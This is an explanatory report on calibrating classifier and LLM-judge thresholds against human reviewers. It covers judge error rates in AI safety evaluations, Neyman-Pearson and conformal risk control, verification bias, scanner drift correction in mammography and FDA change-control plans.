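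The organisation might do better to use its human ratings to measure the system directly than to calibrate the judge. Suppose people rate 500 of the system's answers, and the organisation releases it if no more than four are unsafe. A system with a true unsafe rate of 2 per cent would pass about 3 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 1 per cent would pass 44 per cent of the time. This is not a very good test, but it is better than one that a perfect system fails.

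Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. If 1 per cent of answers are unsafe, the judge needs sensitivity and specificity of about 99 per cent each, assuming the two are equal. A judge that catches 98.4 per cent of unsafe answers, like the one in SARSteer, would need a false alarm rate of at most about 0.9 per cent. As a rough rule, the judge's false alarm rate must be no higher than the unsafe rate being measured.

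None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that task, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. These are tests of which answer people prefer, so they don't show how well current models would recognise unsafe answers.

### Bounding the judge's errors

With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible, which distorts the corrected rate. To prevent this, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the unsafe rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate together, choosing the values that best explain both the human labels and the judge's. They restrict the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate to ranges based on the human labels. These ranges are usually narrow enough to exclude some true values, so the estimates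 are slightly biased but vary less.

In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30 per cent compared with the best alternative. The benefit was greatest when there were few human labels.

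That reduction is useful, but cutting squared error by 30 per cent cuts the typical error by only 16 per cent. For the SARSteer judge, their usual method would allow a false alarm rate between roughly 12 and 16 per cent. With that range, if the measured unsafe rate is 14.5 per cent, the true rate could still be anything from zero to about 3 per cent.

Shen and colleagues also show that at an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, a small error in the judge's assumed false alarm rate biases the result 99 times as much as an equal error in its assumed sensitivity. If the assumed value is wrong and fixed, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

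### When the error rates change

The correction still works if the system under test gives unsafe answers at a very different rate from the sample that people checked. An organisation can therefore measure the judge's errors on a sample with plenty of unsafe answers, then use the judge on a system that rarely gives one. Lee and colleagues show that several rival corrections become biased in this situation. But their own correction requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the system's answers as on the sample.

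The SARSteer results suggest that a judge may not wrongly flag the same share of safe answers on every test set. On AdvBench-audio, a set of 520 harmful requests, the judge flagged only three of one defended model's answers (0.58 per cent). If it had wrongly flagged 13.7 per cent of safe answers there, it would have flagged about 71 even if every answer was safe. Presumably most of these answers were plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

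The choice of answers for the human check may also have inflated the judge's false alarm rate. The judge flagged 45 per cent of the 500 answers, but an average of 24 per cent when Lin and colleagues ran the same five models, with and without their defence, on one of their main test sets. A sample with too many flagged answers would also contain too many false alarms. Reweighting the table so that the judge flags 24 per cent of answers lowers the false alarm rate to about 5.7 per cent. A system with a true unsafe rate of 1 per cent would then score 6.6 per cent, still more than three times the limit.

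A judge's error rates can also change when a developer changes the style of a system's answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 40 per cent of refusals that come with an explanation and 1 per cent of other safe answers. If a third of safe answers are explained refusals, its false alarm rate is 14 per cent. If the developer then trains the system to explain its refusals more often, raising that share to half, the rate becomes 20.5 per cent. The system looks less safe even though it gives no more unsafe answers, and a correction based on the old rate would count the extra false alarms as unsafe answers.

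Language-model judges also tend to give longer answers higher ratings whatever their quality, change scores when the order of the answers changes, and favour answers from their own model family, according to *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The review covered 49 healthcare studies that used such judges. Only 13 tested for any bias, one of them for length, and none examined whether the judge's ratings stayed stable over time. Thirteen of the 49 involved no human experts, so nobody could calculate the judge's error rates from them.

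### Safety scores for voice agents

Singh and colleagues compared people's scores with those of two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations between customers and automated voice agents, half from retail and half from telecoms. People and judges used the same written definitions. The table gives some of the average scores, and its "People" column comes from one annotator.

| Score | Setting | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
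|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action safety | Telecoms | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Irreversible action safety | Retail | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Safety recall | Telecoms | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Safety recall | Retail | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Turn efficiency | Telecoms | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Turn efficiency | Retail | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The language-model judges' scores were close to human scores on turn efficiency, which measures how well the agent avoided unnecessary turns. In telecoms, the two differed widely on both safety scores. Two other annotators also gave high safety scores in telecoms, so the gap is not due to a single annotator. In retail the gap was smaller, and in one case it reversed when a different annotator's scores were used.

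Singh and colleagues attribute much of the telecoms gap to conversations in which the agent should hand the customer over to a person, for example when a SIM card is locked. People recognised the transfer as the safe choice, while the judges sometimes gave credit for it and sometimes marked the agent down for not finishing the task. Singh and colleagues also conclude that people are stricter about safety, which seems to conflict with this example, where the judges are the harsher graders. Whichever grader is stricter overall, with a minimum score of 0.9 for irreversible action safety, the telecoms agents would pass when graded by this annotator and fail when graded by either judge.

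A simple rescaling might not fix this. Across ten measures, GPT-4.1's scores correlated strongly with people's in retail (0.91) but only weakly in telecoms (0.30), so a conversion worked out in retail would give the wrong answer in telecoms.

Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the setting. For one group of retail conversations, Singh and colleagues' figures imply that confirmation precision, a measure of whether the agent's requests for confirmation were necessary, was about 0.97 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, about 0.25 with GPT-5, and 0.48 with the human annotator. Neither model was closer to people on every measure. So when a provider replaces a model with a newer one, the user needs to measure the judge's error rates again, even if the new model is generally more capable. If the judge is updated between two tests of a system, a change in the measured rate may come from the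 judge alone.

### Are people the right reference standard?

All these corrections treat the human label as the truth, but human raters also disagree with one another. Li and colleagues cite HealthBench, a medical benchmark that involved 262 physicians. On its agreement scale, the model judge scored 0.57 to 0.71 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.57 to 0.73 against one another. When a judge disagrees with one physician on a medical question, another physician might well agree with the judge.

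For some measures, human ratings are even less useful for calibrating the judge. Singh and colleagues asked three people how many turns a voice agent needed to recover from an error. For one group of telecoms conversations, their average answers were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns. Correcting the judge to agree more closely with one of these people moves it further from another.

How raters settle disagreements also affects the share of answers they count as unsafe. That share is higher if one rater's flag is enough than if the majority decides, and the choice of rule has the same effect with mammogram readers. Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. A release limit of 2 per cent means little unless it specifies that procedure.

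A judge that is more accurate than the human raters it replaces can also weaken a limit, because the old limit may have allowed for human mistakes without anyone noticing. Suppose human raters catch 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. If they rate exactly 2 per cent of a system's answers as unsafe, about 1.1 per cent are actually harmful. If a perfect judge replaced them and the limit stayed at 2 per cent, systems with nearly twice as many harmful answers would pass.

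The right reference standard depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to predict how people will react to a system, the right target is their ratings, including their quirks. If it is meant to limit harm, the organisation needs a better standard than one rater's opinion, and it has to measure the raters' errors as well as the language model's.

### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to set out how to check automated graders. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to voluntary practices. According to *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, researchers can use the institute's statistical method to check how reliable a grader is while they answer their study's main question.

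The most direct advice comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which both countries belong. It recommends that evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and check the grader for bias and calibration. It also advises them to decide deliberately whether to automate grading at all, because automation can push them towards measuring whatever is easy to score automatically. It suggests using automated tests as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review.

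*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dates the guidance to 24 July. The guidance is mainly about testing what models can do, and it excludes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and the interpretation of results. An organisation with a limit on unsafe answers can use its advice on checking a grader, but it does not explain how to convert the limit. The network still links to the initial draft of AI 800-2.

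When unsafe answers are rare, a representative sample may contain too few of them to show reliably how often the judge misses one. If 1 per cent of a system's answers are unsafe, a sample of 500 contains about five. Even if the judge catches all five, its true sensitivity could be as low as 55 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), so the organisation could not rule out that the judge is nearly as lenient as the invented one. The organisation would do better to check for false alarms on a large representative sample and for misses on a separate collection of unsafe answers, provided that those answers resemble the unsafe ones the system actually gives.

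## How should a threshold be recalibrated?

Picking a new cut-off for a classifier is quick. Most of the work goes into finding out what the old threshold achieved and which of the test items were truly hazardous. An organisation could go about it in this order:

1. Write down what harm the old threshold limited and what it cost to limit it.
2. Measure how well the human process performs now.
3. Have people and the classifier judge the same items, without seeing each other's answers.
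4. Establish which of those items were hazardous by a method independent of both.
5. Choose the cut-off.
6. Confirm the result on items that nobody used in choosing it.
7. Run the classifier alongside the human process before it decides anything.
8. Monitor it, and name in advance the events that will trigger a repeat of the work.

### The harm and the human baseline

A written limit, such as the English referral limit, often covers only one kind of error. The record for step 1 should therefore include tolerable rates for both misses and false alarms, and the number of false alarms the organisation would accept to avoid one miss. In the earlier worked example, the human cut-off was right only if a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Managers who find that ratio unreasonable should say so before anyone tries to reproduce it.

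The human baseline should cover the whole process, including arbitration and requests for better images, under ordinary working conditions. Radiologists in the American study missed far fewer cancers in the laboratory than in the clinic, so a laboratory baseline would have set a classifier a much harder target. Slipping known hazards into the normal workload, as those researchers did, gives a more realistic figure, but a precise estimate requires a good number of hazards. If people catch 84 of 100, their true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 75 to 91 per cent.

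Testing people and the classifier on the same items prevents differences in difficulty from affecting the comparison. It also makes the comparison more precise when the two share many of their errors. Suppose each catches 84 of 100 hazards. The standard error of the difference between their sensitivities would be 5.2 percentage points if they judged separate sets of 100, but 2.8 points if they judged the same set and both caught 80 of the hazards.

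### Why human labels cannot serve as the truth

The easiest way to label the test items is to use the human reviewers' decisions. Suppose the reviewers and the classifier each flag 84 of 100 hazards, with 70 flagged by both.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| People pass | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

People and the classifier each find 84 of the 100 hazards. But if the organisation treats the human flags as the truth, people score 100 per cent by definition, and the classifier appears to find only 70 of 84 hazards, or 83 per cent. The 14 hazards that only the classifier found count as false alarms. A classifier that found all 100 hazards would appear to raise 16 false alarms. To get a perfect score, it would have to copy the people's answers, including their misses.

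The distortion is far worse if human false alarms are counted as hazards. The reviewer in the first worked example flagged 84 hazardous items and 1,571 harmless ones. Suppose a classifier also caught 84 hazards, including 70 that the reviewer caught, and raised no false alarms. If all 1,655 of the reviewer's flags were treated as hazards, the classifier would appear to find 4 per cent of them.

The correct answer for each case has to come from a separate source, such as a biopsy, a filter that collects the particles from an opened vial, or a section cut through the weld. Sometimes only human judgement is available, as with many unsafe answers from language models. The organisation can then use a separate panel whose members have more time and evidence than the ordinary reviewers and don't see anyone else's answer.

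In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration asks device makers how many clinicians take part in such panels, what information they receive and how the maker settles their disagreements. It also asks whether the errors of an imperfect reference standard are independent of the classifier's errors or positively correlated with them. Positively correlated errors make the classifier look more accurate than it is. For example, if a mammogram doesn't show a woman's cancer, a panel that studies the same image as the classifier will label her healthy, and the classifier's decision to pass her will be counted as correct.

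### Hazards that nobody looks for

Even a good reference standard gives misleading results if the organisation applies it only to flagged items, a problem statisticians call verification bias. Hospitals biopsy women they have recalled, and factories examine vials they have rejected, so a hazard that every reviewer missed is never counted.

Checking only the items that at least one reviewer flagged leaves out the hazards both missed, and the more of these there are, the more it overstates each reviewer's detection rate. In the table above, the checks would reveal 98 of the 100 hazards. Each reviewer would appear to find 84 of 98, or 86 per cent, which is close to the true 84 per cent. But if 80 of the 84 hazards each reviewer caught had been the same, the checks would reveal only 88, and each reviewer would appear to find 95 per cent.

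An organisation could try to estimate its total number of hazards the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish and count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If two reviewers each find 84 hazards and 70 of these are the same, the estimate is 84 × 84 / 70, or about 101, which is nearly right. If 80 are the same, the estimate is 88. The method works only if the reviewers' errors are independent, so it gives too low a total when some hazards are hard for everybody to find.

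The remedy is to check a random sample of the items the reviewers passed. In the first worked example, the reviewer passed 8,345 items, 16 of them hazardous. If the organisation checks 1,000 of these at random, each hazard it finds represents about 8.3 among all the passed items. A sample with two hazards, which is about the average, gives an estimated sensitivity of 83 per cent. But there is a 13 per cent chance that the sample has none, which would put the estimate at 100 per cent. There is also a 4 per cent chance that it has five or more, which would put the estimate at 67 per cent or lower.

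Some reference standards are too harmful to apply to a random sample. Screening programmes can't justify biopsies on women who seem healthy just to collect statistics, so they count the cancers that appear later. This takes years, and the count mixes cancers that a reader could have seen at screening with cancers that had not yet grown.

### Four ways to choose the cut-off

Once an organisation knows which calibration items are truly hazardous, it can choose a cut-off that matches human sensitivity, matches human specificity, minimises the expected loss from errors, or caps one error rate. These can give very different cut-offs. Suppose a classifier gives harmless items an average score of 0 and hazardous items an average of 2.5, a separation of 2.5 compared with 2 for people. The table assumes 10,000 items, of which 1 per cent are hazardous. Its last three rows show typical results, because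 those cut-offs depend on which hazards happen to be in the calibration set.

| Method | Cut-off | Hazards missed (of 100) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 1.00 | 16 | 1,571 |
| Match human sensitivity | 1.50 | 16 | 661 |
| Match human specificity | 1.00 | 7 | 1,571 |
| Minimise cost, with a miss worth 99 false alarms | 1.25 | 11 | 1,046 |
| Cap misses at 5% on average, 100 calibration hazards | 0.85 | 5 | 1,960 |
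| Cap misses at 5% with 95% confidence, 100 calibration hazards | 0.44 | 2 | 3,260 |
| Cap misses at 5% with 95% confidence, 1,000 calibration hazards | 0.74 | 4 | 2,280 |

Because the classifier separates cases better than people do, matching human sensitivity reduces only false alarms, and matching human specificity reduces only misses. Any cut-off from 1.0 to 1.5 does at least as well as people on both. Matching also assumes that the human error rate was acceptable and that the organisation measured it accurately. The true rates may match less closely than the measured ones.

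The cost rule from signal detection theory gives the cut-off with the lowest expected loss if the costs and the prevalence are right, but it does not limit either error rate. The cut-off also has to change whenever prevalence does. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with bell-curve scores. Applied to hazards, when hazardous items are twice as common as harmless ones, the cut-off that produces the fewest errors is 0.65, and it flags 25.7 per cent of harmless items. Capping false alarms at 5 per cent requires a cut-off of 1.65, whatever the prevalence.

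### Capping an error rate

Neyman-Pearson classification caps the rate of the more serious error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. Choosing a cut-off that misses no more than 5 per cent of the hazards in the calibration set does not reliably keep the true miss rate within that cap. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 data sets from two bell curves with a separation of 2, and each time chose the cut-off that kept the false alarm rate in the sample to 5 per cent. The true false alarm rate was below 5 per cent only about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

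Their solution is to demand a better result in the sample than the cap itself. Applied to misses, it works as follows. The organisation takes n hazards that played no part in training the classifier and sorts them by score. It may then set the cut-off so that it misses m of them, provided that

the sum, for j from 0 to m, of C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ.

Here α is the cap on the share of hazards missed, δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. In words, a classifier with a true miss rate of α would do this well by luck at most a share δ of the time. For a cap of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the cut-off may miss at most 0 of 59 hazards, 1 of 100 or 38 of 1,000. A smaller calibration set allows a smaller share of misses, which is why the smaller set in the table leads to nearly 1,000 more false alarms.

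Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. As Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, explain, it caps the expected error, averaged over all the calibration sets that an organisation might have drawn. For missed hazards, the rule is

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If the next hazard comes from the same source as the n hazards in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The cut-off is the score of the lowest-ranked hazard that it still catches, which is number m + 1 from the bottom. The next hazard therefore has a chance of (m + 1) / (n + 1) of falling below the cut-off.

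With 100 hazards and a cap of 5 per cent, the conformal rule allows four misses, compared with one for Neyman-Pearson classification at 95 per cent confidence. For a cap of 1 per cent, the conformal rule needs 99 hazards with no misses, while Neyman-Pearson needs 299. But if many factories each calibrated with 99 hazards under the conformal rule, their average miss rate would be 1 per cent, and about 37 per cent of them would exceed the cap.

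The same spread appears in a test on images of gut polyps. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated software on 1,000 images to miss no more than 10 per cent of polyp pixels, then tested it on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the software missed 9.87 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, the software missed more than 10 per cent in about 45 per cent of the splits, though part of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. An average guarantee may suit a vendor that calibrates at hundreds of sites, but a hospital that calibrates once has more reason to want a Neyman-Pearson guarantee.

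The conformal rule also requires that the error not rise as the cut-off becomes more cautious. Misses meet this requirement, but the share of flags that are false does not always, and the original method can fail badly with such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantees to these measures and to rules with several adjustable numbers.

Both methods assume that future hazards resemble the ones in the calibration set. In Grampian, a machine upgrade changed the scores overnight, and neither guarantee would have held afterwards. An overall cap, like an average score for vial defects, can also hide a type of hazard that the classifier always misses. An organisation that wants a cap for each type needs enough examples of each in the calibration set.

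### Finding enough hazards

Under the zero-miss formula used for weld inspectors, a classifier must catch all 299 hazards in a test to show a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If 1 per cent of items are hazardous, finding that many hazards takes a random sample of about 30,000 items, and someone has to determine whether each one is hazardous.

When hazards are rare, there may be too few examples to support a strict cap on the miss rate. Tong and colleagues used 6,365 records from a project that tries to forecast mass killings by states. Only 60 of the records preceded a mass killing, and their method uses half of those to set the cut-off. Even if the cut-off misses none of those 30, the lowest cap the data can support at 90 per cent confidence is 7.4 per cent. For the best of three classifiers, Tong and colleagues suggested a cap of 20 per cent on missed killings if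 forecasters could accept a false alarm rate of up to 40 per cent.

One way to reduce the work is to enrich the test set with known hazards. Suppose it contains 300 hazardous items and 3,000 harmless ones, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 84 per cent. Those two rates need no correction, provided that the items are typical of their kind. But about 35 per cent of flags in this set are correct, because it has 10 harmless items for each hazard instead of the usual 99. To estimate the share in practice, the organisation counts each harmless item 9.9 times, which lowers it to about 5 per cent.

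Archives, the obvious source of known hazards, mostly hold hazards that people found. In the earlier example, the archive would contain the 84 hazards that people flagged but not the 16 they missed. Measured against that archive, people would again score 100 per cent, and the classifier's 14 extra finds would not be counted.

A safer method is to sample some groups of items more heavily than others and record each group's sampling rate. Suppose 30,000 items include 300 hazards, and 240 of those hazards are among the 3,000 items that have a warning sign neither reviewer uses. The organisation checks all 3,000 and a random tenth of the other 27,000. It makes 5,700 checks instead of 30,000 and finds about 246 hazards. About six of these come from the low-risk group, and each counts as ten because only a tenth of that group was checked.

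If the classifier misses 12 of the 240 high-risk hazards and 2 of the 6 low-risk ones, the raw miss rate is 14 out of 246, or 5.7 per cent. The weighted rate, which counts each low-risk hazard ten times, is (12 + 20) / 300, or 10.7 per cent. Without the weights, the organisation would report about half the true miss rate.

Enrichment reduces the number of checks but not the uncertainty, because much of the estimate now depends on six items. Even if the classifier caught all six, it could be missing up to 39 per cent of low-risk hazards (at 95 per cent confidence), which would add nearly 8 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The 299 rule therefore works only if the hazards represent the whole population, so an organisation can't satisfy it by collecting 299 easy ones.

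### Untouched data, then a silent run

A cut-off usually looks better on the items used to choose it than on new ones, so the organisation needs a separate set of items to confirm the result. The FDA asks makers how they will keep test data away from developers and prevent them from learning about it through repeated testing. If the organisation uses the confirmation set to choose a better cut-off, it needs a new set to confirm that cut-off.

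Confirming a threshold on stored data can still miss problems that live data would reveal. In a silent trial, the classifier runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that assessed children's kidneys from images and performed much worse in such a trial. The children were younger than those in the training data (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and their obstruction was more often in the right kidney. The images also looked different, even though they were prepared the same way. Adding age and side to the model improved it only slightly, so these two factors, which the researchers considered first, did not explain most of the drop.

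A silent run measures the flag rate much faster than the miss rate. A clinic that screens 250 women a week has 1,000 results after four weeks, enough to measure a flag rate of 17 per cent to within about 2 points. If 1 per cent of the women have cancer, it would take more than two years to see 299 cancers. During the run, somebody must check the items that only the classifier flags, or verification bias returns. Because nobody acts on the classifier's output, the run doesn't show whether staff will trust its flags too much or too little.

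### What monitoring can see

Some events, such as a new version of the classifier, new equipment or software that supplies its images, or a new site, should trigger a new calibration whatever the monitoring figures show. Other triggers depend on those figures, and a limit on the flag rate is the easiest to set up because it needs no reference standard. At the flag rate in the worked example, the clinic would expect about 41 flags among 250 items, and chance variation would almost always leave the number between 24 and 59. If every score rose by 0.5, the expected number would be about 79.

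Hazards are too rare for a fall in sensitivity to show in the flag rate. If sensitivity dropped from 84 to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the clinic would lose less than one flag a week. Regular random checks of passed items can detect such a fall. With 100 checks a week, the clinic would find about 10 missed hazards a year at a sensitivity of 84 per cent and about 31 at 50 per cent. It would still need several months to be confident that something had changed.

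### Correcting drift without new labels

A method that restores the old operating point without waiting for the truth would close part of this gap. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose one called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment. It has three steps:

1. Collect the classifier's scores on images from the old scanner and on images from the new one.
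2. Match the scores by rank. If 90 per cent of the new scanner's scores are below 0.40, and 90 per cent of the old scanner's were below 0.25, a new score of 0.40 becomes 0.25.
3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in the same way and leave the cut-off where it was.

The researchers trained a standard image classifier on British mammograms and used 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner to set its cut-off where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on mammograms from three other makers' scanners. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

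| New scanner | Cases | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE Healthcare, UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three scanners. The index rose only on the Giotto, where the old cut-off had been badly wrong. On the other two, alignment reduced one kind of error but increased the other by about as much. That is still a success if the organisation had a reason for choosing its operating point.

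The method needed only about 250 cases from the new scanner to restore the balance, and 500 gave stable results when the reference set had 1,000. It also adapted quickly to a simulated software update that sharpened the images. But it converted each week's scores using images from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after the update it had only images from before the change.

Alignment also made the scores more reliable as probabilities on the new scanner. The average gap between the predicted and actual frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the original scanner and 0.29 on the new one, and alignment reduced the new scanner's gap to 0.14. Moving the cut-off alone would not have narrowed the gap, which matters to anyone who uses the scores to weigh the consequences of a decision.

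Alignment's main assumption is that prevalence stays roughly the same. Alignment in effect fixes the share of items that the classifier flags, so it hides any increase in the prevalence of hazards. In the worked example, a cut-off of 2.0 flags 2.75 per cent of items and catches half the hazards. If prevalence rose from 1 to 5 per cent and alignment held the flag rate at 2.75 per cent, the classifier would catch only 37 per cent of hazards.

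Alignment also requires that the classifier still rank items as well as it did before. It never changes the order of the scores, so it cannot help if a new scanner makes cancers harder to distinguish from healthy tissue. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when nobody knows why the scores have changed. They suggest also monitoring the patient population, and waiting a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it so that a person can look for other causes.

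Several of the researchers worked at Kheiron, which made the program tested in Grampian. No independent test of the method seems to have followed. A later survey, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), considers the method as a way to detect drift rather than correct it. The survey concludes that the method detects only changes in prevalence and would need to be used with other detectors.

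### Changing a threshold after approval

Changing a threshold whenever the equipment changes is awkward for a regulator that has approved a particular device. In nuclear inspection, a qualified model is expected to stay unchanged. In the United States, the FDA lets makers of medical devices describe future changes in their original application, through a predetermined change control plan. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can later introduce those changes without applying again.

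The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the 2024 version in August 2025. It recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025). Like FDA guidance in general, it is not binding.

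The 2024 version gives more detail on the changes a plan can include, such as changes to a device's measured performance and to the equipment that supplies its data, so a new cut-off and a new scanner could presumably both qualify. The plan should state whether each change will be made automatically or by hand, and at all sites or only some. Aligning each scanner's scores separately would be automatic and local. FDA was willing to consider automatic changes but suggested that makers set boundaries for them. For a cut-off, this could mean letting the software move it within a set range and requiring a person to decide on any move outside that range.

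The same document gives an invented example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. To use the plan, the maker must show that the false alarm rate has fallen significantly and that sensitivity is no more than a set margin below that of the original device. Comparing each update with the original limits the total loss of sensitivity. If each update only had to come within 2 points of the version before it, five updates could lower sensitivity by 10 points without any of them failing.

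If a maker wants a change that the plan doesn't include, it has to work out under the ordinary rules whether to apply again. If the plan includes the change but the maker departs from the agreed methods or specifications, it will probably have to apply again. It generally has to do so to change the plan itself, too. The 2024 version also includes questions for makers about what will trigger retraining, how they will notice worse performance in particular groups of patients, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version.

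These questions are useful only if the maker hears about a change in time. In Grampian, a change control plan would have helped only if it had listed upgrades to the X-ray machines as a trigger and somebody had told the classifier's maker that one was coming.

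## When does the rule need redesign instead of a new number?

Recalibration works only if a suitable cut-off exists on the classifier's scale. Sometimes none exists, even when the classifier has lower overall false positive and false negative rates than human reviewers.

### A hazard that no cut-off finds

Suppose a classifier gives harmless items an average score of 0 and 90% of hazardous items an average score of 3. It can't distinguish the other 10% from harmless items, so they also average 0. The scores in each of the three groups have a standard deviation of 1. That 10% might be cancers that show only as a change since the last mammogram, when the classifier is given only the new one.

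At a cut-off of 1.5, the classifier finds 93.3 per cent of the ordinary hazards and 6.7 per cent of the hidden ones, so its overall sensitivity is

0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 6.7% = 84.7%.

The classifier's false alarm rate is 6.7 per cent. The person in the first worked example had a sensitivity of 84.1 per cent and a false alarm rate of 15.9 per cent, so the classifier meets the parity criterion on both measures. But if that person finds both kinds of hazard equally well, they catch 84.1 per cent of the hidden ones.

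| Reviewer | Ordinary hazards found (of 90) | Hidden hazards found (of 10) | Harmless flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 76 | 8.4 | 1,571 |
| Classifier, cut-off 1.5 | 84 | 0.7 | 661 |
| Classifier, cut-off 1.0 | 88 | 1.6 | 1,571 |
| Classifier, cut-off 0 | 90 | 5.0 | 4,950 |
| Classifier, cut-off −1 | 90 | 8.4 | 8,329 |

Hidden hazards and harmless items have the same distribution of scores, so any cut-off flags the same share of both. The classifier needs a cut-off of −1 to find as many hidden hazards as the person does, and that cut-off also flags 84.1 per cent of harmless items.

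The classifier's small lead in overall sensitivity disappears once hidden hazards make up more than about 10.6 per cent of all hazards. If they reach 20 per cent, the classifier's overall sensitivity falls to 76 per cent.

To check whether recalibration would be enough, an organisation can find the highest cut-off that gives acceptable sensitivity for each kind of hazard, then take the lowest of these. If the false alarm rate at that cut-off is tolerable, the rule only needs a new number. In this example, finding at least 80 per cent of each kind of hazard requires a cut-off no higher than 2.16 for ordinary hazards and −0.84 for hidden ones. At −0.84, the classifier flags 80 per cent of harmless items, so the rule needs redesign.

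### Signs that a new number will not do

The clearest sign that the rule needs redesign is a kind of hazard that the classifier scores much like harmless items. Averages hide such weaknesses. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It made fewer errors than doctors on average, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5 per cent of the images.

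ROC curves that cross are another warning sign. In the worked example, the classifier's curve is above the person's at low false alarm rates but below it at rates over about 28 per cent. To find 95 of the 100 hazards, the person would have to flag 36 per cent of harmless items and the classifier 51 per cent. A single comparison at a low false alarm rate would miss the crossing. Curves can also cross for less important reasons, such as one reviewer's scores being more spread out, so crossing is a reason to check which hazards each reviewer misses.

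Redesign is also probably needed if the classifier never receives the deciding evidence, such as a lump that a woman mentioned to the radiographer. Moving the cut-off can't supply that evidence. It also can't restore an independent second opinion when two reviewers make the same mistakes. And people who know a fixed cut-off may change what they submit to get the result they want, in which case they can adjust to a new cut-off in the same way.

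### Minimums and an "undecided" outcome

The simplest redesign is to require a minimum sensitivity for every kind of hazard. With a minimum of 80 per cent, the classifier in the example fails at a cut-off of 1.5, whatever its average. This rule requires a larger test, and it protects only against hazards that someone has identified.

A classifier can also leave a case undecided. Under section 9.2 of the draft Annex 22 from PIC/S, companies should consider an "undecided" outcome when a model's confidence score is very low. Under section 9.1, they would log the model's confidence in each test result, where the system allows. They could then calculate how many of the model's mistakes a given confidence limit would have marked undecided. The draft does not define "very low" or specify what happens to an undecided item. Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, assumes that it goes to a person.

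Checking undecided vials by hand takes fairly little labour. If a machine leaves 5 per cent of a batch of 100,000 undecided, inspectors who take ten seconds over each vial need about 14 hours to check them, and the vials can be held until then. An alarm system for deteriorating patients needs a default for undecided cases, because the patients can't wait. Treating those cases as alarms is the cautious choice, but it adds to the number of alarms staff must answer.

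### Two cut-offs with people between them

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) present a method for choosing which items people should review when a classifier has two cut-offs. The program passes anything below the lower cut-off and flags anything at or above the upper one, and people decide the rest. The user sets a limit on how many items people can review, and the method searches for the pair of cut-offs that gives the best result within that limit.

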